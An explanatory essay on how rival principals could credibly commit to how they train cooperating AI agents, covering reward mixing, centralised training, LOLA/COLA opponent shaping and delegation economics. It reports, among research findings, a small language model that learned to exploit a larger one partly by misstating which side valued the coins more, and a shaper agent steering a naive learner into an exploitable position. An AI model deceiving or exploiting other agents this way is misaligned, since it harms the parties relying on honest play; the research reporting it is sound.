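# Credible commitments about training in cooperation between rival AI agents

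## Why would an agent need assurance about how its rival is trained?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task, such as negotiating a price or gathering data, on someone's behalf with little supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation that trains and deploys it and whose interests it serves. When agents with different principals meet, the result for each depends on what both do. Researchers in multi-agent learning have developed various training methods that lead such agents to cooperate, but many of these methods work only if every principal adopts them. A credible commitment about training is one in which a party restricts how it trains its agent and the others have good reason to believe that it keeps to the restriction. Such commitments would let rivals rely on each other to adopt these methods.

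Agents with different principals already interfere with each other. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) describes how crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites accidentally knocked some of the sites offline. Each crawler gained from its own downloads, but all of them lost when a site went down. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party's pursuit of its own interest leaves everyone worse off.

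The usual model of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, A and B, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use, the four possible results are these (A's payoff comes first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
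| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant action, and the same holds for B. Both therefore defect and get −2, when both could have gotten −1 by cooperating.

### How ordinary training ends in defection

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many rounds and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for each round. A learning rule then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that brought more reward more likely. The training process is everything that produces the policy, including the reward, the learning rule, the data, the training partners, the starting weights and the settings.

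The simplest learning rule ignores that the other agent is learning too. Foerster and colleagues call an agent that uses this rule a naive learner. At each step it changes its parameters θ₁ by δ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where V₁ is its expected return, δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇ gives the change in θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest if the other agent's parameters θ₂ stay fixed. In their experiments, two naive learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly usually settled into mutual defection, with a return of about −2 per round.

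Ordinary reinforcement learning can make large language models greedy, even though they have absorbed many human social norms before anyone trains them on a game. Piche and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. All of them started out earning more than greedy players would, but drifted towards greedy play as training went on. A rival that trains its agent in the standard way, for its own benefit, can therefore end up with a greedy agent without intending to exploit anyone.

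Some principals stop training an agent before they deploy it, so its policy stays fixed. Others let the agent keep learning while it plays, so it may behave quite differently after a thousand rounds. A rival would therefore want to know different things about a fixed agent than about one that is still learning.

### Cooperation built into the reward

A common remedy is to change the reward. Suppose each principal trains its agent on the agent's own payoff plus w times the other agent's. With w = 0 the agent is selfish, and with w = 1 it maximises the sum of the two payoffs.

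If B cooperates, cooperating is worth −1 − w to A's agent and defecting is worth 0 − 3w, so cooperating is better if w > 1/2. If B defects, cooperating is worth −3 + 0w and defecting is worth −2 − 2w, so cooperating is again better if w > 1/2. The threshold is the same because cooperating always lowers A's payoff by one point and raises B's by two. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action for A's agent when w is above 1/2.

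*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) offers a check by a different method. It calculates what multiple of the total welfare must be added to every player's payoff before the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to change their action. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with n players, where cooperating costs c and brings a benefit b, this multiple is c/(b(n − 1) − c). Here b = 2, c = 1 and n = 2, so the multiple is 1. Adding the total once to a player's own payoff counts that player's points twice and the other side's once, so the other side's points have a relative weight of one half.

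A principal can safely train its agent to cooperate only if its rival does the same. If both principals choose w = 1, both agents cooperate and each principal gets −1. But if A chooses w = 1 and B chooses w = 0, A's agent cooperates, B's defects, and A gets −3. Further training only reinforces this cooperation, because on the reward that A chose, cooperating against a defector scores −3 and defecting scores −4.

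The agents no longer face a hard choice, but their principals in effect face the original dilemma, since the four payoffs from choosing between w = 1 and w = 0 are exactly those in the table. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) explicitly treats submitting a particular learning agent as a principal's move in the game.

The same thing happens with real language models. Piche and colleagues built a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. In each round a coin is worth ten to one agent and one to the other, and each sees only its own half of the information that settles which is which. Both do best over time by telling the truth and letting the coins go to whoever values them more. The experimenters trained one set of agents on the sum of both rewards (w = 1) and another on each agent's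 own reward (w = 0), using a small Qwen model and eight random seeds. Average rewards per round came out as follows:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 against w = 1 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| w = 1 against w = 0 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| w = 0 against w = 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Against a cooperative rival, an agent trained selfishly scores 50.6 and one trained cooperatively scores 49.9, a difference of less than one point. Against a selfish rival, the scores are 27.5 and 17.5, a difference of ten. The reason to train selfishly in this game is therefore almost entirely fear that the rival has done the same, and good evidence about the rival's training could remove that fear. This result comes from one game and one small model, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gain from defecting is the same whether the rival cooperates or defects.

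Researchers seldom need this assurance in their experiments, because one team usually trains all the agents. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) describes training agents on the sum of their rewards as routine in multi-agent work. According to *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), experimenters have typically given every agent the same mixture of its own and others' rewards. Rivals cannot assume that they were trained alike. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that reward shaping needs the "strong assumption that agents can be forced to be prosocial". Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect little from fixes that change agents' objectives or require everyone to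 use one learning algorithm when private, self-interested developers build the agents independently.

In some games, making only one agent prosocial can help both. In a Stag Hunt, two players can hunt together for a large payoff or forage alone for a small, safe one, and a player who hunts alone does worst. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) found that giving just one of two agents a share in its partner's reward helped the pair settle on hunting, almost as much as giving it to both. This works because the best reply to a reliable hunter is to hunt, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply to a reliable cooperator is to defect. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma the partner may exploit the prosocial agent. They add that even in the Stag Hunt, the partner must be adaptive enough to learn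 to hunt. A principal may therefore want to know something about the other side's training there too, though much less than in a social dilemma.

### The problem as Sun and colleagues put it

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (November 2023), Sun, Stephenson and colleagues state the general problem that some cooperation relies on "hard-wired heuristics in the training process or the learning algorithm", meaning features that a designer puts into training to bring cooperation about. Their examples are changed reward functions, as above, and centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents learn together with shared information and then act separately. They argue that when cooperation depends on such features, an agent needs credible "commitments to opponents' training process" before it interacts with anyone.

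The paper also recommends more research into blockchain-based commitments. Its six authors worked at Flashbots (which researches and builds systems for ordering blockchain transactions), the Ethereum Foundation, the investment firm Pantera Capital and Imperial College London, so a reader may reasonably treat that recommendation with some caution. The diagnosis follows from the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and doesn't depend on the recommendation.

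Sun and colleagues' phrase could mean a promise that A makes to its opponents about A's own training, or proof that A receives about their training. They seem to mean mainly the proof, because they immediately go on to discuss how far one can trust a mediator who supplies it. In practice, each side needs both to make such a promise and to receive such proof.

Suppose A receives proof that B has trained with w = 1 and can no longer change course. A is now safe, but it has no reason to cooperate, because a selfish agent earns 0 against B's agent and a cooperative one earns −1. B can predict this, so it will not train cooperatively, let alone prove that it has, unless it gets assurance about A in return. A's promise to cooperate provides that assurance, and A can safely keep the promise once it has B's proof. The exchange has to happen before play, because a principal that discovers the truth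 from the results has already received a payoff of −3.

### What a party could commit to

A principal could commit to its agent's reward, learning rule, data and training partners, or final policy, but a promise about one of these can leave the principal free to change the others.

The reward is the obvious part of a rival's training to seek assurance about. The cooperators and the greedy agents in Trust-and-Split were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their reward, so an inspector who checked everything else about their training could not have told them apart.

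Yet a promise about the reward does not determine how the agent will play. Foerster and colleagues left both agents' rewards entirely selfish and still obtained cooperation by replacing the naive learning rule with one that takes the other agent's learning into account. Hutter examines a small game in which two principals each choose between two learning rules of this kind. Both do better if both choose the milder rule, but each does better with the more aggressive one whatever the other chooses, so the choice of learning rule is another Prisoner's Dilemma.

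Training data can shape an agent's preferences as a reward can. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports an experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn. The experimenters worked out which decisions a purely self-interested player and a morally motivated player would make, then fine-tuned the model to imitate one set or the other. The training used no game reward, so a commitment that mentioned only rewards would have missed the preference contained in the examples.

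An agent's behavior also depends on its training partners. In another of their games, where agents divide items without talking, Piche and colleagues trained agents against a mixture of current and older copies of themselves. These agents averaged about 111 points. When the researchers removed the older copies but kept the same reward and learning rule, the average fell to about 83, roughly what purely greedy agents earn.

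The remaining option is to commit to the policy itself. If the agent no longer learns, its policy determines how it will behave toward the rival, and facts about training matter only as evidence of what the policy will do. That evidence is imperfect. When Piche and colleagues ran their cooperative training method from eight random seeds, two of the runs still ended in greedy play. Committing to the final policy avoids that uncertainty, but a neural network is hard to interpret, and its owner may have commercial reasons not to show it to a competitor.

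If an agent keeps learning during play, its initial policy is a much weaker guide to its later behavior. Piche and colleagues let a small model keep learning against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about fifty training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, sometimes by misstating which of them valued the coins more. Inspecting the small model at the start would have shown only that it played rather poorly. To predict the later exploitation, a rival would have had to know the reward and the learning rule that remained in force during play.

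### Making, keeping and showing a commitment

Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as an actor's binding itself to a course of action, so that it either cannot go back on it or would lose something by doing so. They call the commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. That belief can be mistaken, so rivals are safer if they require good reason for it. A principal can make a commitment without keeping it, or keep it without being able to show that it has.

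A company might commit to training its agent with w = 1 by signing a contract with penalties, then train it with w = 0. Unless someone can detect the breach, the penalties will do little to deter the company. Without penalties, its promise would be only an announcement, not a commitment. Hammond and colleagues note that those who deploy agents might claim to use one kind of agent or data while using another.

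Less obviously, an honest company can lose too. Suppose a company promises w = 1 and keeps its word, but can't prove it. A cautious rival can't tell this company from one that is lying, so it trains its own agent with w = 0. The honest company then gets −3, one point less than if it had trained selfishly and promised nothing.

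## Which methods of cooperation depend on the rival's training?

How much a principal has to know about its rival's training depends on the method of cooperation. Besides added rewards and centralised training, Sun and colleagues name two learning rules, LOLA and COLA, that need proof about the opponent. An added reward can fail because the rival leaves it out. Centralised training cannot begin unless the rival hands over data. LOLA and COLA use facts about the rival's agent that change with every step of its learning.

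### A reward for influencing others

Training an agent on a mixture of its own and the other agent's payoffs requires access to the other agent's payoffs. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an added reward that does without them. The agent earns it by changing what other agents do. Its reward at each step is

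r = αe + βc

where e is the ordinary reward from the environment, c measures the agent's influence, and α and β are weights that the designer chooses.

Suppose A has just acted and B acts next. The training software looks up the probabilities that B's policy gives to each action b after A's real action a. It then swaps in the other actions that A could have taken, runs B's policy on each of them, and averages the results, weighting every alternative by how likely A was to choose it. The average, p(b), describes how B would act if it paid no attention to A. Influence is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

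c = Σ p(b | a) · log [ p(b | a) / p(b) ]

If A goes left or right with equal probability and B goes the same way nine times out of ten, B's probabilities of going left and right are 0.9 and 0.1 after A goes left, and 0.5 and 0.5 on average. With natural logarithms, c is about 0.37. If B ignored A, c would be zero. When there are several other agents, the software adds up A's influence on each.

This formula doesn't include B's welfare, and Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might influence another uncooperatively. In their simplest test, the influence happened to be helpful. One agent could either open a box that trapped another agent or ignore it and eat apples. Agents trained on their own reward never opened the box, whereas agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, because a freed agent has more ways to react.

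The main experiments used two social dilemmas for five agents, in which each apple is worth one point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so greedy picking ruins the orchard. The final scores for the whole group were as follows:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
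|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards (an earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, with predicted reactions | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat ordinary training, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The scores also slightly overstate how well the method works. They come from the best settings the researchers found, and in Harvest the researchers discarded runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, since an agent that picks none leaves more for the others.

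The version that works through actions requires a lot from the other side. The software needs B's actual policy network to compute what B would have done if A had acted differently, so B's principal would have to give A access to it throughout training. The agents also have fixed roles. Influencers act first, and the agents they influence don't receive the influence reward. The best Cleanup setting had only one influencer, which learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could read its movements as a sign that apples had grown. But in that setting the researchers also rewarded the other agents for being influenced. A principal who wanted to repeat the result with its own single influencer would therefore depend on its rivals to add this second reward.

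When agents influence each other through messages, the listener's principal doesn't need to add anything to the listener's ordinary reward. The listener learns to react only to messages that help it raise that reward, so a speaker that lies loses its influence over time. Jaques and colleagues point out that this depends on repeated interaction and may not hold in a single encounter. It also requires that the listener can still learn, because a frozen agent that had learned to trust honest speakers would keep trusting a dishonest one.

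The last version doesn't need B's policy network. Each agent trains an internal model that predicts the others' next actions from what it has seen them do, and uses the predictions to calculate its own influence. Poor predictions make the reward noisy, so the agent receives it only when the other agent is in view. Because this version can run on observed behaviour alone, Sun and colleagues' claim is too strong here if it means that the method can't run without proof of the rival's training.

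A principal would also want assurance because the scores in the table are totals, and a company cares about what its own agent earns. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents on their own reward plus a share of everyone else's, and a share of 0.85 worked best. The totals were high, but in Cleanup they found no solution with a total above 20 in which every agent finished above zero. Some agents got nothing while others ate the apples. A single owner of all five agents might not mind this, but rivals would, even if they had all kept their promises about the reward. Later work has mostly stayed with the single-owner case. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes social influence as an agent's effect on its "teammates".

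### Training the agents together

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, developed a well-known form of centralised training with decentralised execution, called MADDPG.

Each agent in this method has two networks. The actor is its policy. The critic estimates how much return a choice will bring, and the actor learns by moving towards actions that the critic rates more highly. An ordinary critic for A takes only A's observations and actions as input. This causes trouble when B is learning too, because the same action by A has different results from one week of training to the next. Lowe and colleagues therefore give A's critic everyone's observations and actions:

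Q_A(o_A, o_B, a_A, a_B)

Once B's action is among the inputs, changes in B's policy no longer make A's records out of date, because what happens next depends on the situation and both agents' actions, not on the policies that produced them.

The critic learns from a shared memory of past steps. For each remembered step, its estimate moves towards

y = r_A + γQ_A(o′_A, o′_B, a′_A, a′_B)

Here r_A is A's reward, γ (between 0 and 1) discounts later rewards, and primes mark the next step. To compute a′_B, the software must run B's policy (in practice a slightly delayed copy) on B's next observation. After training, the critics are no longer needed, and each actor works from its own observations.

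Lowe and colleagues tested this on a task in which a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and a listener must reach it. Agents with the shared-information critics reached the target 84% of the time. Agents that learned separately with the same underlying method reached it 32% of the time, and their listener tended to ignore the speaker and head for the middle of the landmarks.

In that task both agents have the same goal. Centralised training would help rivals much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because A's critic would learn the payoff table and A's actor would learn to defect. Lowe and colleagues give every agent a separate critic so that the agents' rewards can conflict. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) covers only the cooperative case, where all the agents share one critic and each agent's policy is available to the others. To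 produce cooperation in a social dilemma, centralised training also needs a changed reward, so rivals would need assurance about both.

Another problem is that training A's critic requires B's principal to supply B's observations, actions and current policy. The shared memory also holds B's rewards, although A's critic uses only A's. Lowe and colleagues didn't consider the data requirement very restrictive, since a researcher who trains agents in simulation already has all the data. They also showed that A can estimate B's policy from the records, and in the speaker and listener task this worked as well as using the real policy. But the estimate still requires B's private observations, which might include a company's costs and its customers' orders if the agents negotiate prices.

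The rivals could instead send their data to a third party that trains both agents. Each rival would then have to trust the third party to use the data as agreed and to return the agents it actually trained. Sun and colleagues warn that whoever supplies the proof of training can in effect choose which of several equilibria the agents reach, and could collude with one side.

Even an honest joint training run protects A only if B deploys the resulting agent. Lowe and colleagues found that agents in competitive settings can adapt too closely to their opponents' behaviour and may fail when it changes. They therefore trained two or three sub-policies for each agent and picked one at random for each episode. This made agents stronger against varied opponents, but it can't stop B's principal from replacing the jointly trained policy. According to the 2024 introduction, MADDPG is no longer widely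 used, but centralised critics, which need shared data, still are.

### Learning rules that anticipate the rival's learning

Foerster and colleagues got agents to cooperate without changing the agents' rewards, using a learning rule they call Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how the other agent learns.

Where a naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against B's present policy, LOLA aims to raise A's return after B's next learning step, Δθ₂:

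V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

To predict that step, the rule treats B as a naive learner with step size η. B will then move in the direction that raises its own return:

Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to B's parameters. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives a good approximation of A's future return:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The last move is to differentiate this with respect to A's own parameters. Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what B gains by changing depends on how A plays. (∇₂V₁ depends on θ₁ too, but Foerster and colleagues drop that part in order to concentrate on B's learning.) With A's step size δ, the change in θ₁ is

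δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The left-hand term is the naive update. The right-hand term is the shaping term, a product of two quantities. ∇₂V₁ gives the changes in B's parameters that would benefit A, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ gives the effect of A's parameters on the direction of B's learning. A therefore moves towards behaviour that will make B learn something useful to A.

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaping term is zero. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, B's average payoff under the table in the previous section is −2 − q + 2p. B gains by lowering q whatever p is, so A cannot redirect B's learning. Shaping requires a repeated game, in which A can respond to B's earlier moves.

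A simplified repeated game shows how this works. Let B cooperate in each round with probability q. Let A cooperate with probability r if B cooperated in the last round, and defect otherwise. In the long run A cooperates in a fraction rq of the rounds, so the averages per round are

V_A = −2 − rq + 2q

V_B = −2 − q + 2rq

B's return rises with q at the rate 2r − 1, so B learns to cooperate only if r is above one half. At r = 0.4 and q = 0.5, B is drifting towards defection. A naive A would reciprocate less, because its own return changes with r at the rate −q = −0.5, and this would speed B's drift. For LOLA with η = 0.5, A's gain from a rise in q is 2 − r = 1.6, and each unit of r raises B's gradient by 2. The shaping term is therefore 0.5 × 1.6 × 2 = 1.6, and A's full update direction is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. A reciprocates more, r passes one half, and B's selfish learning starts to move it towards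 cooperation. If both r and q reach 1, each side gets −1.

Foerster and colleagues' experiments gave the agents richer policies, with one probability of cooperating in the opening round and four more for the possible results of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents ended with an average of −1.06 per round, against −1.98 for naive pairs. The LOLA pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. In a further test the researchers paired the two rules with each other (A's result comes first):

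| | B naive | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **A naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **A uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A earns more with LOLA whatever B does, so a selfish principal would adopt it without any promise from the other side. With the mixed reward, by contrast, a principal that trains cooperatively loses if its rival doesn't. A rule that treats the opponent as a LOLA agent earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than LOLA itself did.

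The result covers a few gradient-based rules in one game. Foerster and colleagues expected that an adversary with a broader search method might find ways to exploit LOLA. Hutter's example in the previous section shows that in another game, choosing such a rule can itself be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What LOLA needs to know about the rival

LOLA's dependence on the rival's training comes from the information in its formula. A has to know the following:

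- **B's parameters.** The formula needs the exact current value of θ₂.
- **B's payoff function.** Without V₂, A can't calculate which way B will learn or how to change it.
- **B's step size.** A has to supply a value for η.
- **B's update rule.** The derivation holds if B follows its own gradient and ignores A's learning.

B's parameters are the hardest to supply because they change whenever B learns, so A would need a new proof each time. Sun and colleagues argue that a LOLA agent needs verifiable proof that its opponent is running the parameters it reports. Foerster and colleagues also let LOLA agents estimate the parameters from observed play, but the agents then cooperated less reliably.

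The step size looks like a technical detail, but a false one can be expensive. In the simplified game above, suppose B's principal reports a naive learner with η = 0.5, when in fact it has frozen the agent at q = 0.5. A's rule keeps raising r in order to teach an agent that can't learn. The results per round are:

| | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|
| A never reciprocates (r = 0) | −1.0 | −2.5 |
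| A always reciprocates (r = 1) | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Each round, A loses half a point and B gains a full point. A's calculation was correct for the opponent that B's principal described.

A mistake about payoffs causes a different problem. B is supposed to gain two points each time A cooperates. If B actually gains less than one, no value of r up to 1 makes cooperation worthwhile for B, and A reciprocates more and more while B keeps learning to defect.

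### When both sides anticipate each other

LOLA assumes that the other agent updates as a naive learner. This assumption is false when both agents use LOLA, the case where rivals would most like to use it. Even so, pairs of LOLA agents did better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma than any other pairing tested.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game where it does. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. Both want the forces to balance, but each also likes to pedal forwards. Their losses (so lower is better) are

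L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Naive learners come to rest where x + y = 1, and there the two losses add up to zero. LOLA agents don't stay at that point. Each calculates that if it pedals a little harder, the other will ease off. With a step size α of 0.1, the predicted easing gives each rider a push of 0.4 forwards, even though its ordinary gradient is zero. If the other rider really were naive, this would work, and the LOLA rider would go on gaining at its expense. When both riders use LOLA, both push. They come to rest only where

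x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α) = 0.8/0.6 = 4/3

and the average loss there is 4/9 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues found the same average over 300 training runs. They call this behaviour "arrogant".

One correction is to have A treat B as a LOLA agent, but then B should treat A as an agent that does so, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that this sequence need not converge. In the tandem game with α = 1, starting from x = y = 0, the naive step is 2, the LOLA step is 6, and the steps at the next two levels are 14 and 30.

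COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, skips the chain and looks directly for a pair of updates that fit each other. Let f₁ and f₂ be the steps that the two agents take from any given parameters. They are consistent if each is the right gradient step given the other:

f₁ = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

Willi and colleagues represent f₁ and f₂ with two neural networks. They train these networks on many sampled pairs of parameters to shrink the difference between the two sides of each equation, then use the networks to train the agents that play the game.

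In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome depended on α, which COLA uses both as the learning rate and as the rate it assumes for the opponent. When α was 0.03, every method tested ended in mutual defection. When α was 1.0, COLA found a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat that earned close to the best possible total payoff, while the method that works through the chain one level at a time failed.

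COLA replaces a false assumption about B's update rule with a stricter one. It still needs B's payoff function, parameters and gradients, and now B must also use an update that matches A's, at the same rate. A promise to use COLA doesn't guarantee matching updates, because the equations can have more than one solution. In the tandem game with α = 1, one solution moves both riders back by 2 from x = y = 0, and another moves both forward by 1. Two honest principals who trained their update networks separately could end up with different solutions. Willi and colleagues found that separate runs usually gave similar solutions, but they tested this only in small games.

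Consistency doesn't remove the arrogance either. For α = 0.1, Willi and colleagues' formulas for the tandem game give a consistent solution that settles at x + y ≈ 1.17. Its average loss is 0.2, about halfway between LOLA's loss and the naive learners' loss of zero. So in this example, roughly half the damage comes from the false assumption, and the rest would remain even if each side had perfect proof of the other's learning rule.

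Letcher and colleagues' alternative, Stable Opponent Shaping, weakens the shaping term when it would pull the agent away from a resting point. Pairs of agents using it brought the average loss in the tandem game back to 0 and still learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet each agent still treats the other as naive. An agent can evidently do well with a false belief about how its rival learns, provided it doesn't act on that belief too strongly.

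### Which assumptions later methods still make

Researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions behind LOLA and COLA, two early opponent-shaping methods. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) write that LOLA is limited mainly because it assumes the opponent's learning rule is known, relies on noisy higher-order derivatives, and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning. They think refinements such as COLA have the same core limits. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) separates the agent's own learning rate from the one it assumes for its opponent, but the opponent in its account of LOLA is still a naive learner.

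A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, no longer differentiates through the rival's update. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains its formula. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average choice in the same situation. For two players, A replaces its advantage at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] · A₂(t)

where the sum runs over earlier steps k, γ discounts older ones, and β sets the strength of the effect. If A's past actions have had positive advantages on balance, the bracket is positive and A favours actions that are good for B. If the bracket is negative, A favours actions that are bad for B. This fits into standard training methods and works with more than two agents. A no longer needs B's parameters or step size, but the formula contains B's advantage, which depends on B's rewards. A principal would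 have to estimate those rewards or take its rival's word for them.

With other methods, an agent tries to learn about its rival from play. Model-free shaping does without the formula for the opponent's update, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) pursues cooperation through inference about the other player. Shaping still has no effect unless the opponent can learn. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their model-free shaper, a small language model, against a copy of the same model that learned naively and updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper kept its own parameters fixed through five of these episodes so that it could observe how the other agent changed. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it used this to steer the naive learner into a position that the shaper could exploit. For the naive learner's principal, the important fact about the rival's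 training would have been that the rival was using a shaper.

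## Does a commitment help if the rival cannot see it?

Economists worked on this question long before anyone trained AI agents. They studied human delegates, such as managers who set a firm's prices or lawyers who negotiate for a client. A principal steers the delegate with a contract that sets what the delegate earns for each outcome, much as rewards steer an AI agent in training.

### Why a commitment must be visible

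Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 but who wants to pay $16,000. A seller who knows the true value has no reason to believe the buyer will walk away. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000, so it is in the buyer's interest to refuse it. A seller who understands this will take the $16,000.

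If the seller doesn't know about the bet, it only does harm, because the seller may hold out for $19,000 and the sale falls through. Schelling calls such a device "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. The bet must also be hard to undo, or the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. And if both sides commit by letter and the letters cross, they may end up bound to incompatible positions.

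Schelling describes two ways to commit through a bargaining agent. One is to give the agent instructions that are hard to change. The other is to use an agent with its own incentives, such as an insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. An AI agent with a frozen policy resembles the bargaining agent with fixed instructions, and an AI agent trained on a changed reward resembles the insurance company.

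### When the rival can see the contract

In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which both players may send delegates and everyone knows the delegates' contracts. They proved that every Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse, can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan remains the best one at every stage of the game.

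The type of contract matters too. Visibility alone doesn't fix the mixed reward, because an agent with w = 1 cooperates even with a rival it can see is selfish.

Suppose instead that each principal leaves its agent selfish but adds two points to the agent's reward whenever both agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's agent now scores 1 by cooperating with a cooperator and 0 by defecting against one. It still prefers to defect against a defector. If it can see that B's agent has a purely selfish reward, it defects, and A gets −2 instead of −3. Two agents with the bonus can cooperate, but they could also get stuck in mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium. Fershtman and colleagues' theorem is stronger because suitable contracts leave only the desired equilibrium.

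### When the contract is hidden

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which B's agent moves first and A's agent replies. A can train a reciprocating agent, which copies B's move, or a selfish one, which always defects (A's payoff comes first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains a reciprocating agent** | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| **A trains a selfish agent** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B can see how A trains its agent, A trains the reciprocating agent, B cooperates, and both get −1. If B can't see it, A's choice can't influence B, so the selfish agent never does worse for A and does better if B cooperates. B expects A to train the selfish agent and defects, so both get −2.

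*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) gives the general result that hidden contracts don't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if two conditions are common knowledge. Some contract must solve the ordinary problems between principal and delegate, such as getting the delegate to work hard, and the two must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected real cases to violate these conditions often. When they do, a contract term that a firm adopts only to motivate its manager may also commit the firm towards its competitors. Similarly, a principal might train its agent to have a feature it wants for reasons unrelated to the rival, such as honesty that customers value. The rival could count on that feature without inspecting anything, as long as the principal would lose more than it gained by removing it.

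Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another gap in Katz's argument. In their example, player 1 makes either a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Without a delegate, player 2 would accept the low offer, so player 1 would make it. But player 2 may pay to hire a delegate under one of two contracts. The tough contract rewards the delegate for refusing low offers and accepting high ones, and the weak contract for accepting any offer. Player 1 can see whether player 2 has hired a delegate, but not which contract the delegate has.

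In one kind of equilibrium, player 2 hires nobody and gets the low offer. In the other, player 2 hires a delegate, usually on the tough contract, and player 1 makes the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the second kind more reasonable. Nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts everything, because player 2 could accept everything for free, so player 1 should infer that the contract is tough. This inference is weaker when the delegate is an AI agent, because a company may use one simply to save labour.

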